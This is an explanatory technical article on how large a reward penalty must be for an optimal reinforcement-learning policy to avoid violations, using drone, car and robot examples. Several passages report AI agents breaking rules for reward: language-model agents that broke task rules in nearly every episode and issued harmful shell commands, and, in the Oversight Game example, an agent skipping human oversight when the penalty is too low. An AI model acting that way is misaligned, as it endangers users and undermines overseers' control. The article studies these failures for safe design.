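# How large a penalty must be to deter unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

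## What a penalty does to an optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards set by a designer. Often the designer also wants the agent to avoid some event altogether, such as a collision. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the event happens. For an agent that optimises perfectly, the required penalty has a definite size, which depends on what the agent could gain by taking the risk.

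### The decision problem

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM, introduces the field with the example of a drone that delivers parcels in a city. The drone moves over a grid of cells. In one cell, the action "north" takes it to the intended cell with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it into a building.

The standard model of a situation like this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (here, the cells), the actions the agent can take in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

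A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state or assigns a probability to each possible action. Flying the drone once under a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of cells and actions from take-off to the end of the episode. Because of the wind, one policy can produce many different trajectories.

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 9.0. The expected return of a policy is the average return over all the trajectories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. When there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always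 takes the same action in a given state.

### Why designers use penalties

A violation is the event the designer wants never to happen, which for the drone is a crash. It ends the episode unless stated otherwise. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) use this setup in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, where entering an "error state" stops the process. They define a policy's risk as the probability that it ever enters one.

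Penalties are appealing partly because they are convenient. The agent still has a single number to maximise, so existing training software runs unchanged and each training step takes about as much computation as before. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties, but give these among the reasons why such penalties are popular across deep learning.

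Penalties are also needed in practice, because rewarding only success can reinforce bad conduct. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks that came with rules, such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each forbidden action, a credit for the compliant one, and a few demonstrations brought violations close to zero. On TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent issues real shell commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success did not differ significantly, but it was very low both without the penalty (about 12%) and with it (10%), so the result is little evidence about highly capable agents.

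### The penalised objective

Suppose the drone crashes at step T. A penalty P then lowers the return of that trajectory by P × γ^T, since discounting shrinks penalties exactly as it shrinks rewards. Averaging over all trajectories gives the quantity that the agent maximises:

penalised value = task return − P × ρ

Task return here means the expected discounted sum of rewards, excluding the penalty. The discounted violation probability, ρ (rho), gives a violation at step T a weight of γ^T. If a policy crashes with probability 1%, always at step 50, and γ is 0.99, then ρ is about 0.006. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses the penalised problem in this form.

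The formula penalizes a crash rather than prohibiting it. The penalty is on the same scale as battery use or lost minutes, so a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. Ramirez and colleagues object to penalties for this reason. A developer may require a language model to give no unsafe responses, train it with a fixed penalty, and get a model that gives a few of them in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody specified that trade. Geibel and Wysotzki had a related worry about chemical plants, where the return is the yield. They thought it inappropriate for the same number to reflect an explosion that could kill people. They also pointed out that choosing a penalty doesn't tell the designer how probable a violation will be under the resulting policy.

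### A one-step example

Suppose the drone chooses once between two routes. The street route is safe and gives a reward of 10. A shortcut between two towers gives an average reward of 11, including crashes, and has a 0.001 probability of ending in a crash. Any crash would happen immediately, so discounting has no effect and ρ is 0.001.

With P = 500, the shortcut is worth 11 − 0.5 = 10.5, more than the street's 10, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut and crashes on about one delivery in a thousand. With P = 2,000, the shortcut is worth only 9, so the optimal policy takes the street. The two routes are worth the same at P = 1,000, and above that the optimal policy avoids the shortcut.

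The penalty of 500 has a probability of only 0.001, so it lowers the expected return by 0.5, while the drone collects the extra reward of 1 on practically every flight.

### The general rule

The same comparison works for policies of any length. Write G for task return, and take as the benchmark the safe policy with the highest G, where "safe" means having the lowest ρ that the environment allows (zero, if the drone can avoid crashing altogether). A riskier policy is worth less than the benchmark exactly when

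P > (G of the risky policy − G of the safe policy) / (ρ of the risky policy − ρ of the safe policy)

To deter a riskier policy, the penalty P must exceed the extra task return that policy earns over the safe one, divided by its extra discounted violation probability. The threshold penalty P* is the largest such ratio over all the riskier policies. If no riskier policy earns more than the safe one, any positive penalty is enough.

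The maximum matters because the most dangerous policy doesn't always set the threshold. For example, the drone could have a second shortcut, over a rooftop, that yields a reward of only 10.3 but leads to a crash once in 10,000 flights.

| Route | Task return | ρ | Value at P = 500 | Value at P = 2,000 | Value at P = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Between the towers | 11 | 0.001 | 10.5 | 9 | 7 |
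| Over the rooftop | 10.3 | 0.0001 | 10.25 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

A penalty of 2,000 ruled out the towers, but the best choice is now the rooftop. The rooftop's ratio is 0.3 / 0.0001 = 3,000, which is P*. A designer who tested the penalty only against the towers, the obvious danger, would have set it too low.

The ratio also shows that a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the task rewards. Multiplying every task reward by ten raises P* tenfold.

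An agent can also gain from a violation by avoiding further negative rewards. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which every move has a reward of −1, the goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. Entering the unsafe state ends the episode, so without a penalty the total reward is −1, compared with −2 for reaching the goal. The safe route becomes optimal only when entering the unsafe state carries a penalty greater than 1 on top of the usual −1 for the move.

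The timing of the penalty affects the threshold P* through ρ. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 1 and then fail for certain. The penalty comes one step after the reward and γ is 0.1, so it takes a penalty of 10 to cancel the reward of 1. Longer delays raise the threshold exponentially. At a penalty of exactly 10, both choices and every mixture of them have the same value. Failing every time is then still optimal, so P must exceed P*.

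A penalty cannot be too large for an optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems where an inevitable failure arrives within a bounded time, there is a finite threshold above which every optimal policy is safe and does the task as well as any safe policy can. Once the drone keeps to the street, it never incurs the penalty, so doubling P changes nothing. The result requires some task reward. Without one, every policy with the lowest ρ is equally good, including one that keeps the drone on the ground. Li and Shi saw this in training, where task success fell to zero in every run that had a penalty and no reward for the outcome.

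### How designers choose the number

In practice, few designers compute the threshold. Massiani and colleagues describe the usual penalty as "a mere heuristic". *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey on autonomous driving, gives a basic safety reward in which the collision penalty is "manually defined".

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of the practice. It examines 19 publications, ten of them closely. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards. All eight had picked some weights, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. This takes a lot of compute, since each adjustment requires another training run, and weights found this way may fail in a setting that nobody tried.

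Knox and colleagues then compared, without any training, the return of a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with the return of a car that stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the published reward functions, and the crash scored higher in seven of them.

Their next check uses the threshold ratio in reverse, fixing the penalty and solving for the risk. With the drone's penalty of 500, an extra return of 1 justifies a crash probability of up to 1/500. For each driving reward, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which setting off would be worth as much as staying parked, and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even the lowest of the nine rates was about 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, but the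 result also holds for the other eight.

One argument for such lenient penalties is that a car crashes constantly when it begins to learn, so a heavy penalty may teach it not to move, which is the correct policy given its skill at that point. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that the reward specifies what the designer wants and should not vary with how well the agent currently drives. If a gentler penalty helps at the start, the designer can raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

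### Violations have more than one cause

That exchange mixes up problems that call for different remedies. One is that P is below P*, so that the optimal policy itself takes the risk. Another is that the learner has not found the optimal policy: the penalty may be ample, but training stopped too soon or settled on something poor. And an agent can commit violations while it explores, when it tries actions in order to discover what they do. A penalty cannot prevent these last violations, because an agent that learns only from experience finds out about the cost by incurring it. (Shields, which block unsafe actions before the agent can carry them out, are one response.)

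In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained the same algorithm with a small penalty and with a large one, on tasks where following the target path means breaking the safety rule. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane, but was rewarded for following a path that swung out to 2.5 metres. The share of safe test episodes was 1.8% with the small penalty and 100% with the large one. For a simulated quadrotor whose target path was a loop that rose above a permitted ceiling, the share went from 47.3% to 99.9%. We would expect these results if the small penalty were below the threshold and the large one above it, although trained policies are only a rough guide to optimal ones.

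The vehicle's typical sideways error also doubled under the large penalty, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. Some of the increase must come from the safety requirement, since the vehicle cannot both stay in its lane and follow the path. But Yun and colleagues also trained a policy behind a filter that corrected unsafe actions. That policy was safe in every episode too, had a sideways error of only 0.53 metres, and did better on speed and heading. So the large penalty was enough to keep the vehicle in its lane, but the learner failed to find a better policy that was also safe.

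Readers often cannot tell from published results whether unsafe behaviour came from the reward or from imperfect optimisation. Knox and colleagues complain that most of the driving papers they studied closely judged trained policies by measures other than return, which hides how much each cause contributed to frequent collisions. The threshold P* concerns only the reward. A real learner may still act unsafely when the penalty is above P*. If the penalty is below P*, better training will make the problem worse, because the agent takes the profitable risk more reliably as it approaches the optimum.

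## A violation at the end of a long, unlikely chain of events

The threshold P* depends on averages over every trajectory, including those too unlikely for a designer to think of. A long, improbable chain of events can raise P* whether the chain ends in a violation or in the reward.

### When the failure is rare

Suppose a shortcut earns the drone 1 unit more than the safe route, received on entry. Once inside, the drone cannot turn back, and it crashes only if 20 gusts in a row blow the wrong way, each independently with probability 1/2. The probability of a crash is therefore 1/2^20, or about one in a million. Without discounting, P* is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Even a penalty of a million lowers the shortcut's expected return by only about 0.95, less than the 1 unit it gains, so the optimal policy still takes the shortcut.

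Discounting raises the required penalty, P*, even further. If γ is 0.95 and the crash comes at step 20, the penalty is discounted to 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its size, while the reward arrives at the start and keeps its full value. P* therefore rises to about 2.9 million.

A one-in-a-million risk also accumulates over repeated flights. A fleet that flew the shortcut 2^20 times would have a 63% chance of at least one crash. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an event with a very low probability at any one time will, given enough time, happen with probability one.

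The threshold is this high only because the drone cannot turn back. If it could leave the shortcut at any point by giving up 5 units of reward, a perfectly safe policy could enter, collect the reward and leave only after 19 bad gusts in a row, which almost never happens. Staying for the last gust would avoid that loss but risk a crash with probability 1/2, so P* would be 5 / (1/2) = 10. The threshold would be lower because the drone could decide after 19 gusts, when the probability of a crash is one half, instead of only at the entrance, when it is one in a million.

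### When the reward is rare

In the opposite case, the violation is entering a restricted zone, and the episode continues afterwards. The drone gets no reward if it stays out. If it enters, it has a 1% chance of finding a task that gives a reward of 1 per step for 10,000 steps, and otherwise gets nothing. Without discounting, entering is worth 100 on average, so P* is 100.

With a penalty of 10, the drone gains 90 on average by entering, so the optimal policy enters every time. The penalty looks large enough, though, because in a typical run the drone loses 10 and gains nothing. A designer who inspected 50 trajectories with a violation would have a 60% chance of seeing only losses.

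Discounting lowers this threshold because the reward is spread over a long future, while the penalty comes immediately. The chance of finding work is worth about 63 when γ is 0.9999, about 10 when γ is 0.999 and about 1 when γ is 0.99. If an engineer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 to make the drone plan further ahead, a penalty of 10 is therefore no longer large enough, even though the rewards haven't changed.

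### Why a finite environment has a finite threshold

The largest ratio, which defines P*, exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1. This isn't obvious, because a policy may choose actions at random with any probabilities, so there are infinitely many policies.

The proof begins with the deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. For example, a grid of 25 cells with four directions has 4^25, or about 10^15. Each policy has a finite task return, because rewards are bounded and discounted, and each has a definite ρ. Since only finitely many policies are riskier, the largest ratio among them is finite.

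Allowing random policies cannot raise the required penalty. A random policy's task return and ρ are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. If every riskier deterministic policy is worth less than the best safe one, any average that includes a riskier policy is worth less too. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) uses the related fact that a finite set of deterministic policies contains an optimal one for every linear weighting of several objectives, even when random policies are allowed.

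Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove a similar theorem in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021). Their "ethical" reward function punishes norm violations and rewards praiseworthy acts, and the designer chooses its weight. They show that if an unethical deterministic policy is optimal at the current weight, some larger weight makes it worse than an ethical one. The largest weight needed for any of these unethical policies rules out all of them. The theorem assumes that some policy achieves the best possible score on both parts of the ethical reward at once. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, restates the result for a single penalty on violations.

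Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, train small language models to reason while capping how implausible their text may become, as measured by a larger model. They prove that an optimal policy respects the cap almost surely, but only as the penalty goes to infinity. If the text has a maximum length, however, there are finitely many possible texts, so the argument above gives a finite threshold for an optimal policy.

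### How fast the threshold can grow

A finite threshold may still be enormous, because it can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the first example, each further gust adds one state and doubles P*, even without discounting. With 30 gusts instead of 20, P* passes a billion.

Where perfect safety is possible, the required penalty cannot grow faster than that unless the rewards or transition probabilities also change. Let n be the number of states other than violations, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability. If a deterministic policy can cause a violation, some path leads from the start to the violation. Removing any loops leaves a path of at most n steps, each with a probability of at least p, so ρ is at least (γp)^n.

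The other half of the ratio has a limit as well. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, two policies can differ in task return by at most (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ). (The range must include 0, the reward per step after an episode ends.) Together these give a cautious bound:

P* ≤ (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ) × ρ₊)

Here ρ₊ is the smallest positive discounted violation probability of any deterministic policy. Any penalty above the right-hand side is sufficient. In the example with 20 gusts, γ of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 58 million, 20 times P*. It is larger because it allows for an agent that gains the maximum reward at every step forever, whereas the shortcut gives its reward only once.

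A designer needs the probabilities to calculate ρ₊, and small errors in them multiply. If each gust blows the wrong way with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5, the crash probability falls by a factor of about eight, and P* without discounting rises from about 1.0 million to 8.6 million. Such probabilities matter more when moves are unreliable, because the agent has less control over where it ends up. In a deterministic system, a deterministic policy either always causes a violation or never does, so only delay can make a positive ρ small.

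A designer also cannot choose one penalty that works for every set of probabilities. For any fixed penalty P, a shortcut that gains 1 and crashes with a probability below 1/P is still worth taking. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a more general result about replacing a rule, such as "never enter this state" or "eventually reach that one", with discounted rewards that can depend on the history of the run. For some environments, every such reward scheme has transition probabilities under which an optimal policy for the rewards is not optimal for the rule.

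That difficulty comes from discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) replaces the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. Its simplest construction requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. A later construction requires neither. Both reward the agent only for following the rule, so there is no task reward to outweigh the reward for compliance.

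### When no finite penalty is enough

The finiteness proof relies on there being a smallest positive violation probability. If the agent has a continuous choice, there may be none.

Suppose the drone chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, earns v, and crashes with probability v². Any crash happens at once. The penalised value is v − Pv², and its slope is 1 − 2Pv, so for any P above 1/2 the best speed is

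v = 1/(2P)

The best speed is never zero for any finite P. At P = 500, the best speed is 0.001 and the crash probability is one in a million. At P = 5,000, the best speed is 0.0001 and the crash probability is one in 100 million. The threshold ratio at speed v is v/v² = 1/v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero, so P* is infinite.

Some movement is worthwhile however large the penalty because the crash probability grows with v², so the first small increase in speed from rest brings a proportional gain but hardly any risk. Continuity alone would not have this effect. If the crash probability were 0.01v, the ratio would be 100 at every speed, and any penalty above 100 would stop the drone.

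A large penalty still limits the risk in such cases. An optimal policy must be worth at least as much as the best safe policy, so its extra ρ is at most its extra task return divided by P. If the drone can gain at most 1 by taking risks, a penalty of 1,000 keeps the extra ρ to 0.001 or less. A designer who can accept a small risk can therefore use this bound to choose a penalty even when P* is infinite.

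Even this assurance fails when rewards are unbounded. Suppose that for every whole number k there is a gamble that starts with a guaranteed violation and then yields a reward of k² with probability 1/k. Its expected reward is k. For any penalty P, every gamble with k above P is worth taking, although most such gambles yield nothing. No policy is optimal, because a larger k is always better.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, advises against penalties because, if the reward has no upper limit, the agent may find it worthwhile to violate a norm for a very high reward. Alcaraz likens this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite stake. The objection is decisive for unbounded rewards. But with discounting and a known maximum reward per step, the total cannot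 exceed r_max / (1 − γ), and the designer can take that limit into account when setting the penalty.

Alcaraz also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, which would make the loss grow with the reward at stake. Doing so would raise a negative reward to zero, and a second violation would bring no further penalty. The thesis instead ranks avoiding violations above earning reward.

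A penalty of any size can also fail if it is applied to the wrong quantity. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate this with two texts and a rule that the running average of a cost must never exceed 1. The first text has costs of 1 and 1, follows the rule and receives a reward of 1. The second has costs of 2 and 0, breaks the rule at the first step and receives a slightly higher reward. Both have a total cost of 2, so a penalty proportional to total cost lowers their values equally, and the second text always keeps the higher value. A penalty for breaking the rule would lower only the second text's value.

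### A margin on the violation probability

A designer can fix the speed example by removing the very small risks. If the motor can't run below a speed of 0.1, the drone either stays still or has a crash probability of at least 0.01. The largest ratio is then 0.1/0.01 = 10, so any penalty above 10 keeps it still.

The general assumption, a violation-probability margin, is that for some positive number η, every policy that is not perfectly safe has a violation probability of at least η. Taken literally, this is stricter than necessary. A drone that moves at speed 0.1 with probability one in a thousand, and otherwise stays still, has a crash probability of only 0.00001. But its expected gain shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of expected gain to crash probability is still 10. For a one-off choice like this, it is enough for the margin to hold for deterministic policies.

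Late violations are a more serious problem, because η bounds the violation probability but the penalised objective contains ρ. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves a finite-penalty theorem under this margin for an AI agent and a human overseer who share one reward. The proof counts the expected penalty as at least P × η, without discounting violations that come late.

The omission makes the stated threshold too low in some cases. In the paper's gridworld experiment, asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each per step and γ is 0.99. If the agent can stay safe only by asking, and the human only by overseeing, at every step forever, the total discounted cost is 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. Now suppose that acting alone once leads unavoidably to a violation 100 steps later, after which nothing more happens. Any policy with a fixed positive chance of acting alone at each step will eventually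 do it, so η is 1 and the theorem requires a penalty above 20. But a penalty of 30 that arrives 100 steps later is discounted to about 11, which is less than the cost of staying safe, so acting alone is optimal. The penalty would have to exceed about 55 to deter the agent from acting alone.

Setting the margin on ρ instead fixes the problem. Alternatively, if every unsafe policy has at least probability η of causing a violation within T steps, the designer can replace η with η × γ^T. In the example, this gives the correct figure of 55.

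### Finding the threshold by search

When the model is finite and known, a designer can compute P*. The designer first ignores the task rewards and solves for the lowest possible ρ, then picks a penalty P, solves for an optimal policy, and calculates its ρ. If that ρ is above the minimum, the designer raises P and solves again.

The search works because the optimal policy's ρ never rises with P. Take two penalties, P₁ < P₂, with optimal policies whose task returns are G₁ and G₂ and whose discounted violation probabilities are ρ₁ and ρ₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own penalty:

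G₁ − P₁ρ₁ ≥ G₂ − P₁ρ₂

G₂ − P₂ρ₂ ≥ G₁ − P₂ρ₁

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves (P₂ − P₁)(ρ₁ − ρ₂) ≥ 0. Since P₂ is larger than P₁, ρ₂ cannot exceed ρ₁.

In the earlier example with three routes, a designer could start with a penalty of 500 and keep doubling it. The best route is between the towers at a penalty of 500, over the rooftop at 1,000 and 2,000, and along the street at 4,000. P* must therefore lie between 2,000 and 4,000, and the designer can narrow it down by repeatedly halving that interval. Doubling reaches even large thresholds in few steps, and from a starting penalty of 1 it passes the threshold of 2^20 after 21 doublings.

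A quicker method uses the threshold ratio as the next penalty to try. With no penalty, the towers are best, and their ratio against the street is 1,000. At P = 1,000, the rooftop is best, with a ratio of 3,000. At P = 3,000, nothing beats the street, so P* is 3,000.

The proof covers ρ, but the undiscounted probability of a violation can rise as the penalty P grows. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a fast policy earns 1 more than the safe policy but has a 1% chance of a violation at step 1. A slow policy earns 0.9 more than the safe policy and always causes a violation at step 100. Its ρ is only 0.0059, compared with 0.0095 for the fast policy. When P passes 28, the optimal policy changes from fast to slow, and the probability of a violation rises from 1% to 100%. The safe policy becomes optimal only when P reaches about 152. A designer who stopped raising P at 100 because ρ had fallen would have made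 a violation certain. For tasks that end, Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations at all, so that distant but inevitable ones keep their full weight.

Trying many penalties does not reveal every possible compromise. Suppose a fourth route has a task return of 10.5 and a ρ of 0.0005. It beats the towers only when P is above 1,000 and the rooftop only when P is below 500, so it is never optimal. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states more generally that a sweep over weights finds only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the achievable combinations of average returns. This doesn't affect the search for P*, because the best of the safest policies always lies on that boundary.

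Convex hull value iteration finds the optimal values for all weights in one computation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how the algorithm stores a set of value vectors, instead of a single number, for each action in each state, and passes these sets backwards from later states to earlier ones. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues build on it by computing the part of the hull they need, picking out the ethical policies, and solving for a weight that makes those policies better than all the others on the hull from every state. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that they aim for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

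All of this requires a solver that finds an optimal policy. Trial-and-error learning may not find one, which can mislead a designer searching for a large enough penalty, as Neufeld's experiment shows. The agent played a small version of Pac-Man in which eating a ghost earned 200 points but broke a rule. After 9,000 training games, an ordinary agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game and an agent with a weighted penalty ate 0.142. A third agent, which ranked the rule above the score and so needed no penalty size, learned the same policy as the second, with the same 0.142 ghosts per game. Adding a filter that blocked forbidden moves cut the figure to 0.001, so nearly all these violations were avoidable. Incomplete learning was the likely cause, and raising the penalty further would probably not have helped.

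## Simulated cars and walking robots: crashes that can be delayed

Computing P* exactly requires a finite environment with known probabilities, which designers of cars or walking robots rarely have. But if nothing in the environment is random, and every crash happens soon after it becomes unavoidable, a short formula gives a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) prove the formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and build a training method around it.

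### Too late to brake

Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car whose agent can press the accelerator, the brake or neither. The car has not yet hit the pedestrian ahead, but it is so close and so fast that it will do so even if it brakes at once. They call a state like this irrecoverable, meaning that no violation has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. A second car, further back, can still stop if it plans several steps ahead.

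An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. The engineer has to specify the violations, such as touching a pedestrian, but not the irrecoverable states, since finding those would require knowing the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state.

The formula needs an upper limit, H, on the time to failure from any irrecoverable state. For the car, the braking time sets this limit. A car moving at 20 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second stops after 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. If the pedestrian is closer than 25 metres, the car hits them within 2.5 seconds whatever the agent does. At ten decisions per second, H is 25 decisions.

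Other failures take longer. If the delivery drone flies too far from its only charger with 500 steps of battery left, it can stay in the air for 500 steps before it comes down, so H is at least 500.

### The formula and its proof

In this set-up, the episode continues after a violation. The agent stays in the unsafe state and receives a penalty of C at every step, forever. This is equivalent to a single penalty of P = C / (1 − γ) at the moment of the violation, so with γ = 0.99, P is 100 times C.

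The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one. Let every task reward lie between r_min and r_max. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and then pay C forever, which is worth

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever and earn at least r_min at each step, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). This exceeds the value of the unsafe action when

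C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With such a C, every unsafe action has a lower value than every safe action in the same state. An optimal policy that starts in a safe state therefore never causes a violation.

The formula is a special case of the threshold ratio. If a violation is certain to occur at step H, ρ is γ^H. Dividing the largest possible gain in task return by that ρ gives the formula's C / (1 − γ).

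Strictly, the exponent should be H + 1, because the agent also earns a reward for the unsafe action that takes it into the irrecoverable state. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this small correction raises the required C from 0.106 to 0.117. The figures below use the published formula unless stated otherwise.

The difference r_max − r_min is the most that the agent can gain per step by being unsafe, and dividing by γ^H offsets the discounting of the penalty. The final − r_max accounts for the task rewards that the agent loses after a violation. If rewards lie between 0.5 and 1 and H is 10, the right-hand side is −0.45, so losing those rewards is enough to deter the agent without any penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, C must exceed 1.11, because a crash would spare the agent further negative rewards.

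### Why delay weakens the penalty

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required cost rises steeply with the time to failure:

| Longest time to failure, H | C must exceed | As a single penalty, P |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 25 steps (the car) | 0.29 | 29 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 steps (the drone's battery) | 151 | 15,120 |

Delaying the crash longer lets the agent collect rewards for more steps and discounts the penalty further. For long delays, the required penalty doubles about every 69 steps.

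H is measured in decisions rather than seconds, so making the agent decide more often can make a penalty too small. If the car's agent decides 100 times per second instead of ten, H rises from 25 to 250. With γ still at 0.99, the required C rises from 0.29 to 11.3, although the car and its brakes are the same. Also raising γ to 0.999 lowers the required C to about 0.28.

The formula often asks for more than is necessary, because it supposes that the unsafe agent always earns the maximum and the safe agent the minimum. Suppose that reckless driving earns 1 per step for 100 steps before a crash, while careful driving earns 0.8 per step forever. The reckless driver's total is about 63 and the careful driver's is 80, so even C = 0 is enough, compared with the formula's 1.7. (Massiani and colleagues derive a tighter threshold from what the agent can actually earn.)

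A designer can also avoid the delay by applying the penalty earlier. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) adapts the method of Thomas and colleagues to robots that can get into irreversible states, and penalises entering such a state. If the drone were penalised on passing its point of no return, a single penalty just above 1 would be enough, instead of 15,120. However, a person or a learned classifier must then recognise the point of no return.

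Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train such a classifier to estimate the probability that an action leads to a violation. At every step, they subtract that estimate, multiplied by a penalty rate, from the agent's reward. Their lower bound on the rate assumes that the estimated risk rises steadily before a violation, and counts penalties only from the step where the risk passes a chosen level. For a violation after 100 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and no risk at the start, the bound is about 18 if that level is 0.9 and about 5 if it is 0.5.

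### Learning from imagined falls

The formula describes an optimal policy, but a robot has to learn its policy, preferably without many real falls. Thomas and colleagues therefore let the agent practise on a learned model of the dynamics. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), first collects some data with random actions and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs an episode in the real environment (in their tests, a physics simulator) and stores what happened.
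2. The algorithm refits an ensemble of neural networks to all the stored data. Each network predicts the next state and reward, with a measure of uncertainty. The networks differ because they start from different random settings and see the data in a different order.
3. It takes the lowest and highest rewards observed so far and recalculates C from the formula.
4. Starting from stored real states, it imagines short trajectories of H steps, picking one of the networks at random to predict each step.
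5. It updates the agent's value estimates and policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined data. Any unsafe state, real or imagined, gets the value −C / (1 − γ).

The imagined trajectories are short because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors compound. After many steps, the imagined robot may be in a position no real robot could reach. But the trajectories should be long enough to show the fall that follows a mistake. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps, found 10 slightly better, and used it throughout.

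With H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the formula becomes C > 0.11 × r_max − 1.11 × r_min. C therefore depends much more on the lowest observed reward than on the highest. If the robot learns to run faster and r_max rises by 1, C rises by only 0.11, whereas a single reward 1 below the previous minimum raises C by 1.11.

### What a pessimistic model can guarantee

A learned model may wrongly predict that an action is safe. Thomas and colleagues prove a second result for a model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of one. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. The agent evaluates each action by assuming that the worst state in the set will follow, both now and at every later step. With a calibrated model, these pessimistic values never exceed the true ones.

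By the first result, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min / (1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is also below this threshold. Any action whose pessimistic value reaches the threshold is therefore safe. If at least one action in a state reaches it, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. When rewards are between 0 and 1, the threshold is zero.

The guarantee is conditional and is weakest where the agent has the least experience. In unfamiliar states, the set must be large to be sure of including the true next state, so there may be no action that reaches the line. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the same notion of calibration and argues that safe exploration is almost impossible without a prior model. SMBPO starts with random actions and no model, so nothing prevents its early falls.

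The version that Thomas and colleagues tested also departs from the theorem by averaging the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst. They found that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. But averaging undermines the calculation of C. Suppose that four of five networks predict that an action is safe and worth 50, and the fifth predicts an immediate fall, worth −11. The worst prediction is −11, but the average is 37.8, so the agent prefers this action to a certainly safe one worth 35. Averaging treats the disagreement as a one-in-five risk of falling, and a penalty calculated for certain crashes is too small for such risks. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed 25 to deter the agent.

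### Four robots in a simulator

The tests used four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged runner Cheetah-no-flip, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. A violation was a fall, except for Cheetah-no-flip, where it was the head touching the ground. The robots were rewarded for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step without a fall, because it would have deterred falls by itself.

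They ran every algorithm five times on each robot. Four of the competitors were safety methods without a learned dynamics model:

- Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger;
- Lagrangian relaxation, which adjusts the weight of a safety constraint during training;
- SQRL, which adds a filter that rejects risky actions;
- RCPO, which penalises predicted risk.

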